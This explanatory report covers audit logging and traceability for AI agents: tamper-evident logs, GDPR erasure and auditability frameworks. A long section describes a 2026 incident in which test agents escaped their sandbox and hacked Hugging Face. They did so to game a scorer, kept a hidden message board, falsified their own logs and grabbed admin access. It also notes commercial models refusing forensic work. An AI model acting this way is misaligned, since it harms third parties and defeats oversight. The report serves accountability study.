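A record that nobody can change is useful even if it is false. It preserves what agent B's software reported at 14:02, so the software's supplier can't later substitute a more favorable version. If the payment service's ledger shows a different account, the auditor has a contradiction to investigate.

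Agreement between independent sources is the best available evidence that a record is true. If agent B's log, the payment service and the recipient's bank all show the same account number, the money probably went to that account. But three logs that copy their data from agent B count as only one source, however many signatures they have.

### Right to History: a log on the user's own computer

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang built a program, PunkGo, to provide one. Only its central component, the kernel, can write to the log. An agent submits each action to the kernel, which checks the agent's permissions and budget, adds a record to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. For actions that need approval, the kernel also records the request and the person's answer.

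On a fast desktop computer, the kernel took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and could handle about 400 actions a second. At 10,000 records, a proof was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds to produce. Larger logs were a problem because the prototype loads every hash in the log each time it adds a record or builds a proof. Zhang tried to test it with 100,000 records and found this impractical. A proof for a million records would be tiny, but this version of PunkGo couldn't realistically build a log that large.

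In one test, Zhang changed the third of five records directly in the database, and the proof for that record failed, as it should. In another, an independent program successfully checked the proofs for ten records. These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but its designer chose them.

Zhang treats the agents as untrustworthy but assumes that the kernel, the processor and the storage work correctly. The design doesn't protect against anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. PunkGo can therefore protect owners from their agents, but an owner couldn't use it to convince a bank that the log is genuine. Zhang proposes sending root hashes to an outside party and running the kernel in protected hardware, but PunkGo does neither yet.

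A record described as "complete" may also omit refused actions. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, the kernel recorded the 15 within the agent's permissions but not the five it refused. Zhang defends this as a deliberate trade-off and says that logging refusals could be an option. For payments, logging refusals should be the default, because a refused request can be the only evidence that agent B later split a refund to avoid P7.

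PunkGo also records what the agent reports about an action, without checking it. An agent could report that a command succeeded when it failed, and the kernel would accept the report as long as the format was correct.

### Proof of Execution: a certificate for the whole task

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to prevent missing records by giving only one component, the Effector, the credentials to change anything outside the agent. Before the Effector makes a payment, it must send a record to a separate recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If the company keeps those credentials from every other program, no payment can go out without a record.

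Each task starts with a contract that states who the agent acts for, what it may do and for how long. Afterwards, a program checks the records and issues a signed certificate only if:

- the gateway authorised the task under a valid contract
- the gateway allowed each action that had an effect, and the action stayed within the permission
- nothing took effect after the gateway refused it
- the hashes and signatures in the records are correct
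- the saved inputs and software versions match their recorded hashes

The saved inputs include the replies from outside services, so an auditor can replay the refund using the payment service's original reply, without sending the money again.

Rhodes and Kang also derive a limit on how often the certificate could be wrong:

chance of a false certificate ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

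Here ε₁ is the chance that an effect goes unrecorded, ε₂ is the chance that the agent used an input nobody declared, and ε₃ is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The cryptographic term is extremely small, so the other three determine the result. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them, because they depend on how well each company manages its credentials and software. If a leaked credential made ε₁ equal to 1%, the formula could guarantee nothing better than 1%, however strong the signatures were.

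The formula also assumes that nobody has compromised the signing keys of the gateway or the recorder. A company that controls both could invent a history and issue a valid certificate for it. The design is therefore much more useful for supervising agents than for proving a company's honesty to its customers.

Rhodes and Kang measured a prototype on one machine:

| Task | Without Proof of Execution | With it | Increase |
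|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The percentages vary widely, but the design adds about 2.5 to 2.7 milliseconds in each case, which is negligible next to a model's response time. The gateway accounts for 1.1 milliseconds of the delay, and more complicated rules would take longer.

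Storage could add more overhead. A task with eight events needs about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, so 10,000 tasks a day would take up about 330 megabytes over 30 days, not counting the saved inputs. Rhodes and Kang estimate that these inputs could add 10 to 100 times as much for an agent that reads long documents, or roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes.

In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the prototype rejected every altered record and every recorded action that had bypassed the gateway. It rejected no unaltered records. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the same company, acknowledge that the design guarantees these results and that the results don't show how it would withstand an attacker who had stolen a signing key.

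A certificate also doesn't show whether the contract was sensible. If Maria's contract allowed agent B to send up to 1,500 euros to any account, the refund to the wrong account could still receive a valid certificate.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent record

Suppose the customer mentioned an illness in her complaint and now wants the company to erase it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and to have errors corrected. Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) explains that both rights conflict with the permanence of a blockchain, a chained register that many parties keep copies of. A hash chain inside one company causes a similar problem, because deleting a record breaks the chain.

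The right to erasure has exceptions. A company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so Maria's employer could probably keep the records of a disputed refund. Zhang suggests that the AI Act's logging duty might also justify keeping records, but that duty doesn't cover refunds.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the board rejects the idea that the difficulties of blockchains excuse anyone from complying with the GDPR. The guidelines don't deal specifically with agents' logs, but a company that chose to make its own log permanent could hardly expect more leniency.

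The usual solution is to store personal data, such as a customer's complaint, outside the chain and keep only its hash in the log. When the customer asks for erasure, the company deletes the complaint, and the chain remains valid because the hash hasn't changed.

The remaining hash can still reveal an account number unless the company mixed a secret value into it. The company must delete that secret along with the complaint. It should use a different secret for each customer, because deleting a shared one would affect everyone else's records. Once the secret is gone, the company can't check the customer's own copy of the complaint against the log.

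Other fields may also identify people. A record with Maria's name, a time, an amount and a complaint number contains personal data even without the complaint. The company could replace names with random codes and keep the list of codes somewhere it can delete entries. But Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that registering just a hash in a transparency log still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

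If personal data is already in the chain, the company has to alter a record to remove it. The deletion marker in Sharif's format keeps the original record's hash so that checking software can accept the mismatch at the next record. But an administrator could use a marker to destroy evidence and give a customer's request as the reason. A second person should approve each deletion, and the company should keep proof of the request.

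Zhang suggests encrypting each person's data with a separate key before it enters the chain, then destroying the key when that person asks for erasure. The hashes cover the encrypted text, so the chain stays valid after the key is destroyed. PunkGo doesn't include this yet. The method would work only if the company destroyed every copy of the key, including those in backups. The encrypted text would also remain in the log, where anyone who later broke the encryption could read it.

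These precautions matter most before a record leaves the company. Maria's employer can alter its own log if it has to, but it can't make the operator of a transparency log delete an entry. Registering only the root of a Merkle tree that covers a large batch of records would be safer. The root lets the company prove that any one of them existed, and it reveals nothing about an individual customer.

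## What the incidents of 2026 showed about tracing agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had given them security exercises from a test called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

The victim, the developer and a team of outside researchers have each published an account. Together, the accounts show which of the twelve questions each party could answer from its own records and how long it took to answer them.

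### Nine days to identify the agents

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The intervals start when the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems.

| Event | Date (UTC) | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | – |
| Hugging Face notices | By 13 July, 14:14 | Less than 58 hours |
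| Hugging Face tells the public about an unknown attacker | 16 July | 5 days |
| An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that finds the link | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI tells the public that its models did it | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | 26 August | 46 days |

The second row is partly an inference. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so the team must have noticed the intrusion by then. Some accounts date the attack from 9 July, when the agents were still preparing it on other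 companies' systems. Counting from that date would add about two days to each interval.

Hugging Face noticed the attack fairly quickly but couldn't tell who was behind it. On 16 July it had more than 17,000 logged events and still didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

OpenAI had the opposite problem, since it held the agents' logs but didn't know the agents had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, and neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.

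OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between their incidents almost by accident. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. Its responders found that the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials revoked, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

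That server name pointed to OpenAI, but the published reports don't say when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there recognised it. The name would not have proved much, because OpenAI could have been another victim of the same attacker. An agent identifier that Hugging Face could read might have saved several days, but nobody can count on agents that use stolen credentials to supply one.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

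OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble well before the break-in:

- **26 May, 46 days before:** Agents in a training run reached the internet through a shared internal software store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others there and some cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June, 14 days before:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
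- **5 July, six days before:** The agents' activity had crashed the store, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

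These warnings show that OpenAI's main problem was that information did not reach the leaders who needed it, not a lack of logs. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or its significance. Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze, Hugging Face's security tools produced several signals during the attack, but nobody combined them in time or raised their priority.

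The clearest gap in the answer to question 9 (who was asked, what they saw and what they decided) also concerns the advice of 27 June. OpenAI's report gives the decision but not what the on-call staff saw, which rule they applied, or whether anyone more senior was consulted. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the staff made a bad decision or a reasonable one based on poor information.

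On 26 May, agents in a separate training run also used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create content on the platform. OpenAI has found no connection with the July attack and doesn't say in its report whether Hugging Face noticed at the time.

### What each company's records could answer

Hugging Face's reconstruction depended on some luck. The agents had used an outside computing environment, rented by a customer of another company, as their base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base while fighting off the intrusion. Hugging Face matched them with its own platform logs and recovered about 17,600 actions. The platform logs alone would have shown that data left, but much less about how the attack was organised.

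The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding with an AI model's help. It had first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

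OpenAI held transcripts of what each agent had done and written, including its reasoning, as well as the contents of the message board and the files in the outside account. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes OpenAI's first statement as filling in the part that Hugging Face couldn't. For the twelve questions, the difference looks like this:

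| Question | Hugging Face on 16 July | After OpenAI and the outside researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which agent acted? | An unknown autonomous system | About 700 agents, running on two OpenAI models |
| 2. For whom, and through what chain? | Unknown | An OpenAI test; many agents also took assignments from other agents |
| 3. Who answers for it? | Unknown | OpenAI acknowledges its role; legal liability is open |
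| 4. What did it do? | More than 17,000 logged events | Also the preparation, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
| 5. In what sequence and context? | An outline | A detailed timeline, with some conflicting times |
| 6. For what recorded reason? | Unknown | Written reasoning exists, but the accounts differ on the motive |
| 7. Which rules were in force? | Its own access rules | Also the test's instructions; OpenAI's rules for stopping a run are unpublished |
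| 8. Did the action comply? | No | No |
| 9. Who was asked, and what did they decide? | Unknown | Only the advice of 27 June, without what staff saw |
| 10. Who could stop or reverse it? | It could cut access and replace credentials | OpenAI could stop the agents themselves |
| 11. Is the record complete and unaltered? | Uncertain | Largely complete, with some small falsifications |
| 12. Can an outsider check it? | No | Partly |

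As the entry for question 2 describes, the outside researchers looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent, which had no authority to give them. An accurate record of who instructed whom can therefore contain no valid grant of authority.

The companies' timelines also disagree in places. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's report, the agents were running commands with full control of their outside base from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. OpenAI's times may be the earliest it could confirm.

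On question 3, Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. The technical reports can help a court establish the facts, but they don't resolve whether a company intends what its agents do when it has told them to do something else.

### Three accounts of the motive

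Hugging Face saw mostly the agents' commands and the results, and inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI, which had access to the agents' reasoning, also says they were looking for solutions online.

The outside researchers read much of the same reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

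The researchers' version is probably closer to the truth, because it explains why agents that already had answers kept going. But it relies on the written reasoning of hundreds of agents that may have had different aims, and such reasoning can omit what actually drove a choice. The reasoning is stronger evidence on question 8, because it shows agents joining the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

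### How long it took to stop them

Hugging Face could block the agents' access to its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents on OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account about eight hours after it was created.

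A complete stop took much longer. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The company claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has tested that claim, and it is much easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened. The alert would also have to lead to a different decision from the one on 27 June.

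### How much the outside researchers could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader one, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts.

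To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, though many had small parts missing. This test is close to the attribution completeness that Maria's employer could calculate, but it starts from messages instead of payments.

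The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. The researchers had to estimate them, and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

Some transcripts were partly false because the agents had worked on ways to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run. They succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the researchers found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the reports don't reconcile them. Either way, the attempts support the six agencies' advice to keep agents from writing to logs.

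The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered much, but can't rule it out. They could have checked if OpenAI had regularly sent hashes of the board to an outside witness.

The volume of material was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a different company's model for at least part of the work would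 have reduced this problem.

The researchers were limited most by what they were allowed to examine. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give a formal starting date of 26 June, but nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the attacks on its own systems. As a result, their report doesn't examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

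OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They stand by their conclusions but admit that, while drafting and editing, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for neutral investigators with the kind of access US transport accident investigators have.

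That criticism is fair about the terms, but the limited review still provided facts that OpenAI's report alone would not have, including the 7% figure. METR itself wants investigations to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. It sees narrower early reviews as a way to publish basic facts sooner.

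The public accounts also changed. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its statement of 21 July. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face had "quietly" changed its report to clarify that the agents had not compromised the company hosting their outside base. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what each organisation knew at the time. An incident report needs version numbers for the same reason a rule like P7 does.

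### Other cases in 2026

In June an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, between 63 and 121 days later. By then, any record of the access in logs kept for only 30 days would have been gone. Hugging Face, by comparison, noticed its intruders in less than three days.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had carried out intrusions during tests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic held its agents' logs, so it could search old test runs for incidents that the victims might never have traced to the company. This gives developers a good reason to review their past runs after any developer has a serious incident.

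The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. At most 19 of the runs, or about 16%, included one, since some runs may have had several. The count is useful because AISI knew the total number of runs, while a victim sees only the actions that reach it and so can't calculate a rate. Wijk and colleagues also link to an AISI incident report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so this behaviour isn't limited to one OpenAI model. Dubach notes that OpenAI describes its incidents involving AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

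### What carries over to ordinary business use

These were mostly test or training systems, and the conditions at OpenAI made misconduct more likely. The company had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it had trained the main model to be very persistent. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that the company uses for customers. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that pays refunds would do anything similar.

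The evidence about tracing applies better to a typical company, partly because Hugging Face was running an ordinary production system. If anything, a typical company would find tracing harder, because OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, call in specialists and give outside researchers a huge amount of computing power. Maria's employer would have far fewer records to search, but its model supplier might refuse to share the model's reasoning.

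If agent B misused another company's system, Maria's employer would be in OpenAI's position and might first hear of it from the victim. The victim probably wouldn't know agent B's name and might have only a stolen credential, an account name or a server address, the kinds of detail that connected the two investigations in July. The employer should therefore be able to search its agents' logs for these details.

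## How published frameworks divide the questions

The twelve questions are one way to divide the problem, and several research groups have published others. The older frameworks address AI models and the companies that build them. More recent ones address agents directly, some starting from the verdict an auditor has to reach and others from the authority a person hands over.

### From auditing models to auditing agents

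Mökander and colleagues' *Auditing Large Language Models* (2024) separates three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, a model audit examines the model itself, and an application audit examines a product built on it. A company could commission all three and learn that its supplier is careful and that its AI agent usually handles complaints well, but it still wouldn't know why a particular payment went to the wrong account. Nian and colleagues criticize such frameworks more generally for not addressing what happens once a model can act, delegate tasks and deal with outside services.

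In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues considered agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which correspond roughly to questions 1, 10 and 4. They outlined how these measures might work but did not build an audit system.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the records much stronger protection. According to Nian and colleagues, its log is append-only and hash-chained, and each entry names an actor. But the entries cover stages in a model's life, such as the start of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or the completion of a deployment. The log has no entries for tool calls, retries or handovers between agents. If the refund went wrong because someone had put a new model behind agent B that week, the log could help because it would record the change of model,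 though not the refund itself.

### Five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from what an auditor should be able to write down at the end of an audit. They express the verdict as a list of five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each part depends on a different property of the system, which they call a dimension of auditability:

| Part | Auditor's question | Dimension | A possible entry for the refund |
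|---|---|---|---|
| s | What happened? | Action recoverability | Agent B refunded 1,200 euros to a stated account |
| c | In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | First attempt, with no earlier refusal |
| ν | Did it comply? | Policy checkability | Violated P7 |
| r | Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Agent B, started by agent A, acting for Maria |
| σ | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Evidence integrity | Hash-chained and signed records |

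The entry for ν has to be "comply" or "violate", so it stays empty if the missing approval field makes P7 undecidable.

Most of the twelve questions fit somewhere in this list. Questions 1 to 3 come under r, question 4 under s, question 5 under c, questions 7 and 8 under ν, and questions 11 and 12 under σ. Some fit only loosely. For example, r identifies the parts of the system that led to the refund, but the customer may still not know who at the company is accountable for it.

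Evidence integrity supports the other four dimensions, and policy checkability also needs action recoverability and lifecycle coverage. Attribution is a separate requirement because a company could establish that the refund broke P7 without knowing who had set agent B to work.

Nian and colleagues claim that the five dimensions are both necessary and sufficient. They argue convincingly that each is necessary, because any one can fail while the others hold, which leaves the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy.

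To show that five are enough, the paper considers some candidates for a sixth. It puts timeliness under policy checkability, because it already measures the delay before a violation can be detected. Interpretability depends largely on having the right fields in each record, so it belongs to action recoverability. The paper treats privacy as a constraint on the design, because privacy limits how a company may collect and keep evidence. It concludes that any other candidate would also be either part of one of the five or a constraint.

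Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is informal and that they have no formal proof. They also allow that robots, or agents working under real-time safety limits, might need further dimensions. A bigger difficulty is that they need only five dimensions because of the verdict they chose. An auditor who also had to report whether anyone could have stopped agent B would need a sixth. The records could be complete, signed and decisive about P7 without showing whether Maria had a working stop button, which is more than a design constraint. Nian and colleagues could fairly reply that their subject is judging past actions. Still, their choice of verdict explains why the framework gives so little room to human decisions. It includes approvals as phases and fields but leaves out what the approver saw.

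### When a system counts as auditable

The framework turns the dimensions into a test with seven measures, including action coverage and attribution completeness. The company sets a threshold for each measure, and a run of the agents counts as auditable only if it meets all seven. A company therefore can't make up for missing delegation chains by recording payments in more detail.

Three further measures cover the quality of an audit and the effort it takes, but they do not determine whether an audit is possible. They are the delay before a violation becomes detectable, the time needed to verify the log, and the average depth of the recovered delegation chain, counted back from the agent that acted to the first gap.

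Suppose that 24 of the 40 refunds have the full chain of agent B, agent A and Maria, with a depth of three. The other 16 records name agent B and Maria but not agent A, so their depth is one. The average is:

(24 × 3 + 16 × 1) ÷ 40 = 2.2

Those 16 records get no credit for including Maria's name. This is strict but seems right, because nothing in them shows how the work got from her to agent B. When several agents jointly cause an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of who influenced whom. That network would be much harder to recover.

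Nian and colleagues also divide the methods by when someone can use them. Before deployment, a developer can inspect code and settings and notice, for example, that the payment tool has no approval step, but the inspection can't show what the agent will do. While the agent runs, an enforcement point can check its actions and create protected records of them, although it can often identify only the agent that made the call, not who set that agent to work. Afterwards, an investigator can combine whatever records survive, but can't restore a field that nobody captured, and signing a log at that stage doesn't show that nobody changed it earlier. The paper concludes that a company needs all three.

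For developers who want to start now, the paper proposes an Auditability Card, a short disclosure modelled on the documentation that often accompanies AI models. The card has one question for each dimension and another about what happens when logs are missing. The paper includes a completed card for Aegis, the enforcement point its authors helped to build. Aegis records and signs full tool calls, but it captures only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in way to recover from lost logs. A buyer could learn a lot from six answers like these if suppliers are as willing to admit their products' gaps.

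### What the 617 findings measure

*Auditable Agents* includes a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit, a program developed by members of the group behind the paper, searched their code for patterns associated with security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

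These findings cover only security. The scan did not measure what share of actions the projects record, whether their logs show who delegated a task, or any other property in the verdict. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that security is a prerequisite because a project that doesn't validate its tools' inputs is unlikely to have trustworthy records of those tools. The connection is plausible but fairly weak, since a project could record every dangerous command in full, and one with no findings could keep no log at all.

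The count of 617 findings may also include many false positives. The researchers ran a later version of Agent Audit on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and got 680 raw findings. Automated sorting classed 615 (90%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. The researchers list 31 of the other 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The same proportion may not hold for the six projects, but only 134 of their 617 findings (22%) were in the highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues describe the scan as a lower bound on the problem, which would be fair for a count of confirmed weaknesses but not for a raw total.

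Some of the six are also research projects, very different from a system that pays customers. Generative Agents, for instance, simulates the inhabitants of a small town. The researchers did not examine commercial systems, which they acknowledge may have audit tools that aren't visible in public code.

The rest of their evidence comes from tests of Aegis and implicit execution tracing, the method for identifying which agent wrote a text. So they have tested working components, all from their own group, but have never measured all five dimensions on one deployed system and produced a verdict.

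### Starting from delegated authority

Surapani and colleagues begin with the person who delegates to an agent. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In their view, few documented systems reliably achieve all three. Their paper reviews 89 sources and proposes an architecture but does not test it.

They arrange everyone and everything involved in an action by where its authority comes from:

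| Level | Role | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user, or person whose data is involved | Maria; also the customer |
| 1 | Operator or deployer | Maria's employer |
| 2 | Main agent, which plans the task | Agent A |
| 3 | Sub-agent | Agent B |
| 4 | Tool or service | The payment service; the complaints inbox |

This arrangement usefully includes the customer at level 0, whereas most of the other frameworks treat her as someone outside the system who complains later. It also has a separate level for the deployer, the organisation that takes operational responsibility, so question 3 has a clearer place here than in the five-part verdict.

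Surapani and colleagues separately track who passed authority to whom and where information came from and went, which an ordinary log often mixes up. In a confused deputy attack, for instance, authority passes correctly from Maria to agent B, but the payee comes from a fraudster's complaint. Their design compares both records when a tool is called and checks whether the text that prompted the action was allowed to prompt it.

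This partly answers question 6. It follows the account number back to the complaint, so it doesn't depend on agent B's written reasoning. But it requires software that can trace information through a model. Because a model can reword or combine what it reads, the origin of a payee will be much easier to trace than the origin of a decision to be generous.

The review covers five topics: identity and credentials, delegation, enforcement while the agent runs, prompt injection, and audit. All are controls except prompt injection, a way around them in which hidden instructions in a document or message take over an agent. Surapani and colleagues draw seven requirements and a four-layer architecture from the review, then apply the requirements to three setups that companies could deploy today. They claim little originality for the principles, most of which come from classical computer security.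 Their contribution is to apply these principles together to agents and to identify what remains unsolved, mainly enforcement while the agent runs and limits on what an agent may combine from several sources.

Compared with Nian and colleagues, they treat identity, delegation and enforcement as separate subjects. Their basic description of a tool call includes the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegation, the session and the evidence of origin, but not the result. That makes sense for software that checks whether to allow a refund, but an auditor also has to know whether the refund was paid.

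*Who Governs the Machine?*, by Kurtz and Krawiecka, proposes the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, which also starts from identity. The taxonomy deals with governing the accounts and credentials that software uses, so it is mainly relevant to questions 1 to 3.

### The attempt to start a standard

None of these frameworks would let Maria's employer and a bank join their records automatically. That would require a common format, and the IETF is one body that might define it.

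*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session on the subject. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to set up a working group. The proponents, Kühlewind of Ericsson, Henk Birkholz, and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, wanted companies to be able to establish who initiated an action, under which authority, and how permissions changed along the way.

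Most of the mechanisms proposed in the request already exist, including token exchange, trace identifiers, attestation and transparency logs. The request also listed extensions to web requests, and possibly to access tokens, so that both could carry the information that links one record to another. Only the data model for the records was entirely new. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the same month, accordingly describes auditing as a layer that connects events recorded in the other layers.

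Relying on so many existing standards means depending on the groups that maintain them. Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz wrote to the group responsible for OAuth to ask for its views. They acknowledged that their work would probably depend on the group's work on authorisation and delegation, and their request named six areas of overlap.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July, about six weeks after Kühlewind filed it. The request's public history does not include a reason. The overlap may have been a concern, but that is only a guess.

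The IETF scheduled the session for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and draft charter and ten for questions to the room. It excluded presentations of draft solutions, so participants were to discuss whether and why to do the work before debating log fields. The planned examples were an individual user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text.

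Flanagan mentions the session in her post on the meeting. A search found no published minutes or decision, so it is unclear whether a working group will form. Even if one forms, a finished standard is probably years away.

### The twelve questions compared

The table compares three frameworks for agents with the guide that six cyber security agencies published in May. "Covered" means the basic model or advice calls for most of what an auditor would need, even if it leaves the format open. "Partly" means it deals with some of this or only mentions the subject. Some of the ratings are debatable.

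| Question | Nian and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Six agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which agent acted? | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2. For whom, and through what chain? | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3. Who answers for it? | Partly | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| 4. What did it do? | Covered | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| 5. In what sequence and context? | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
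| 6. For what recorded reason? | Absent | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| 7. Which rules were in force? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
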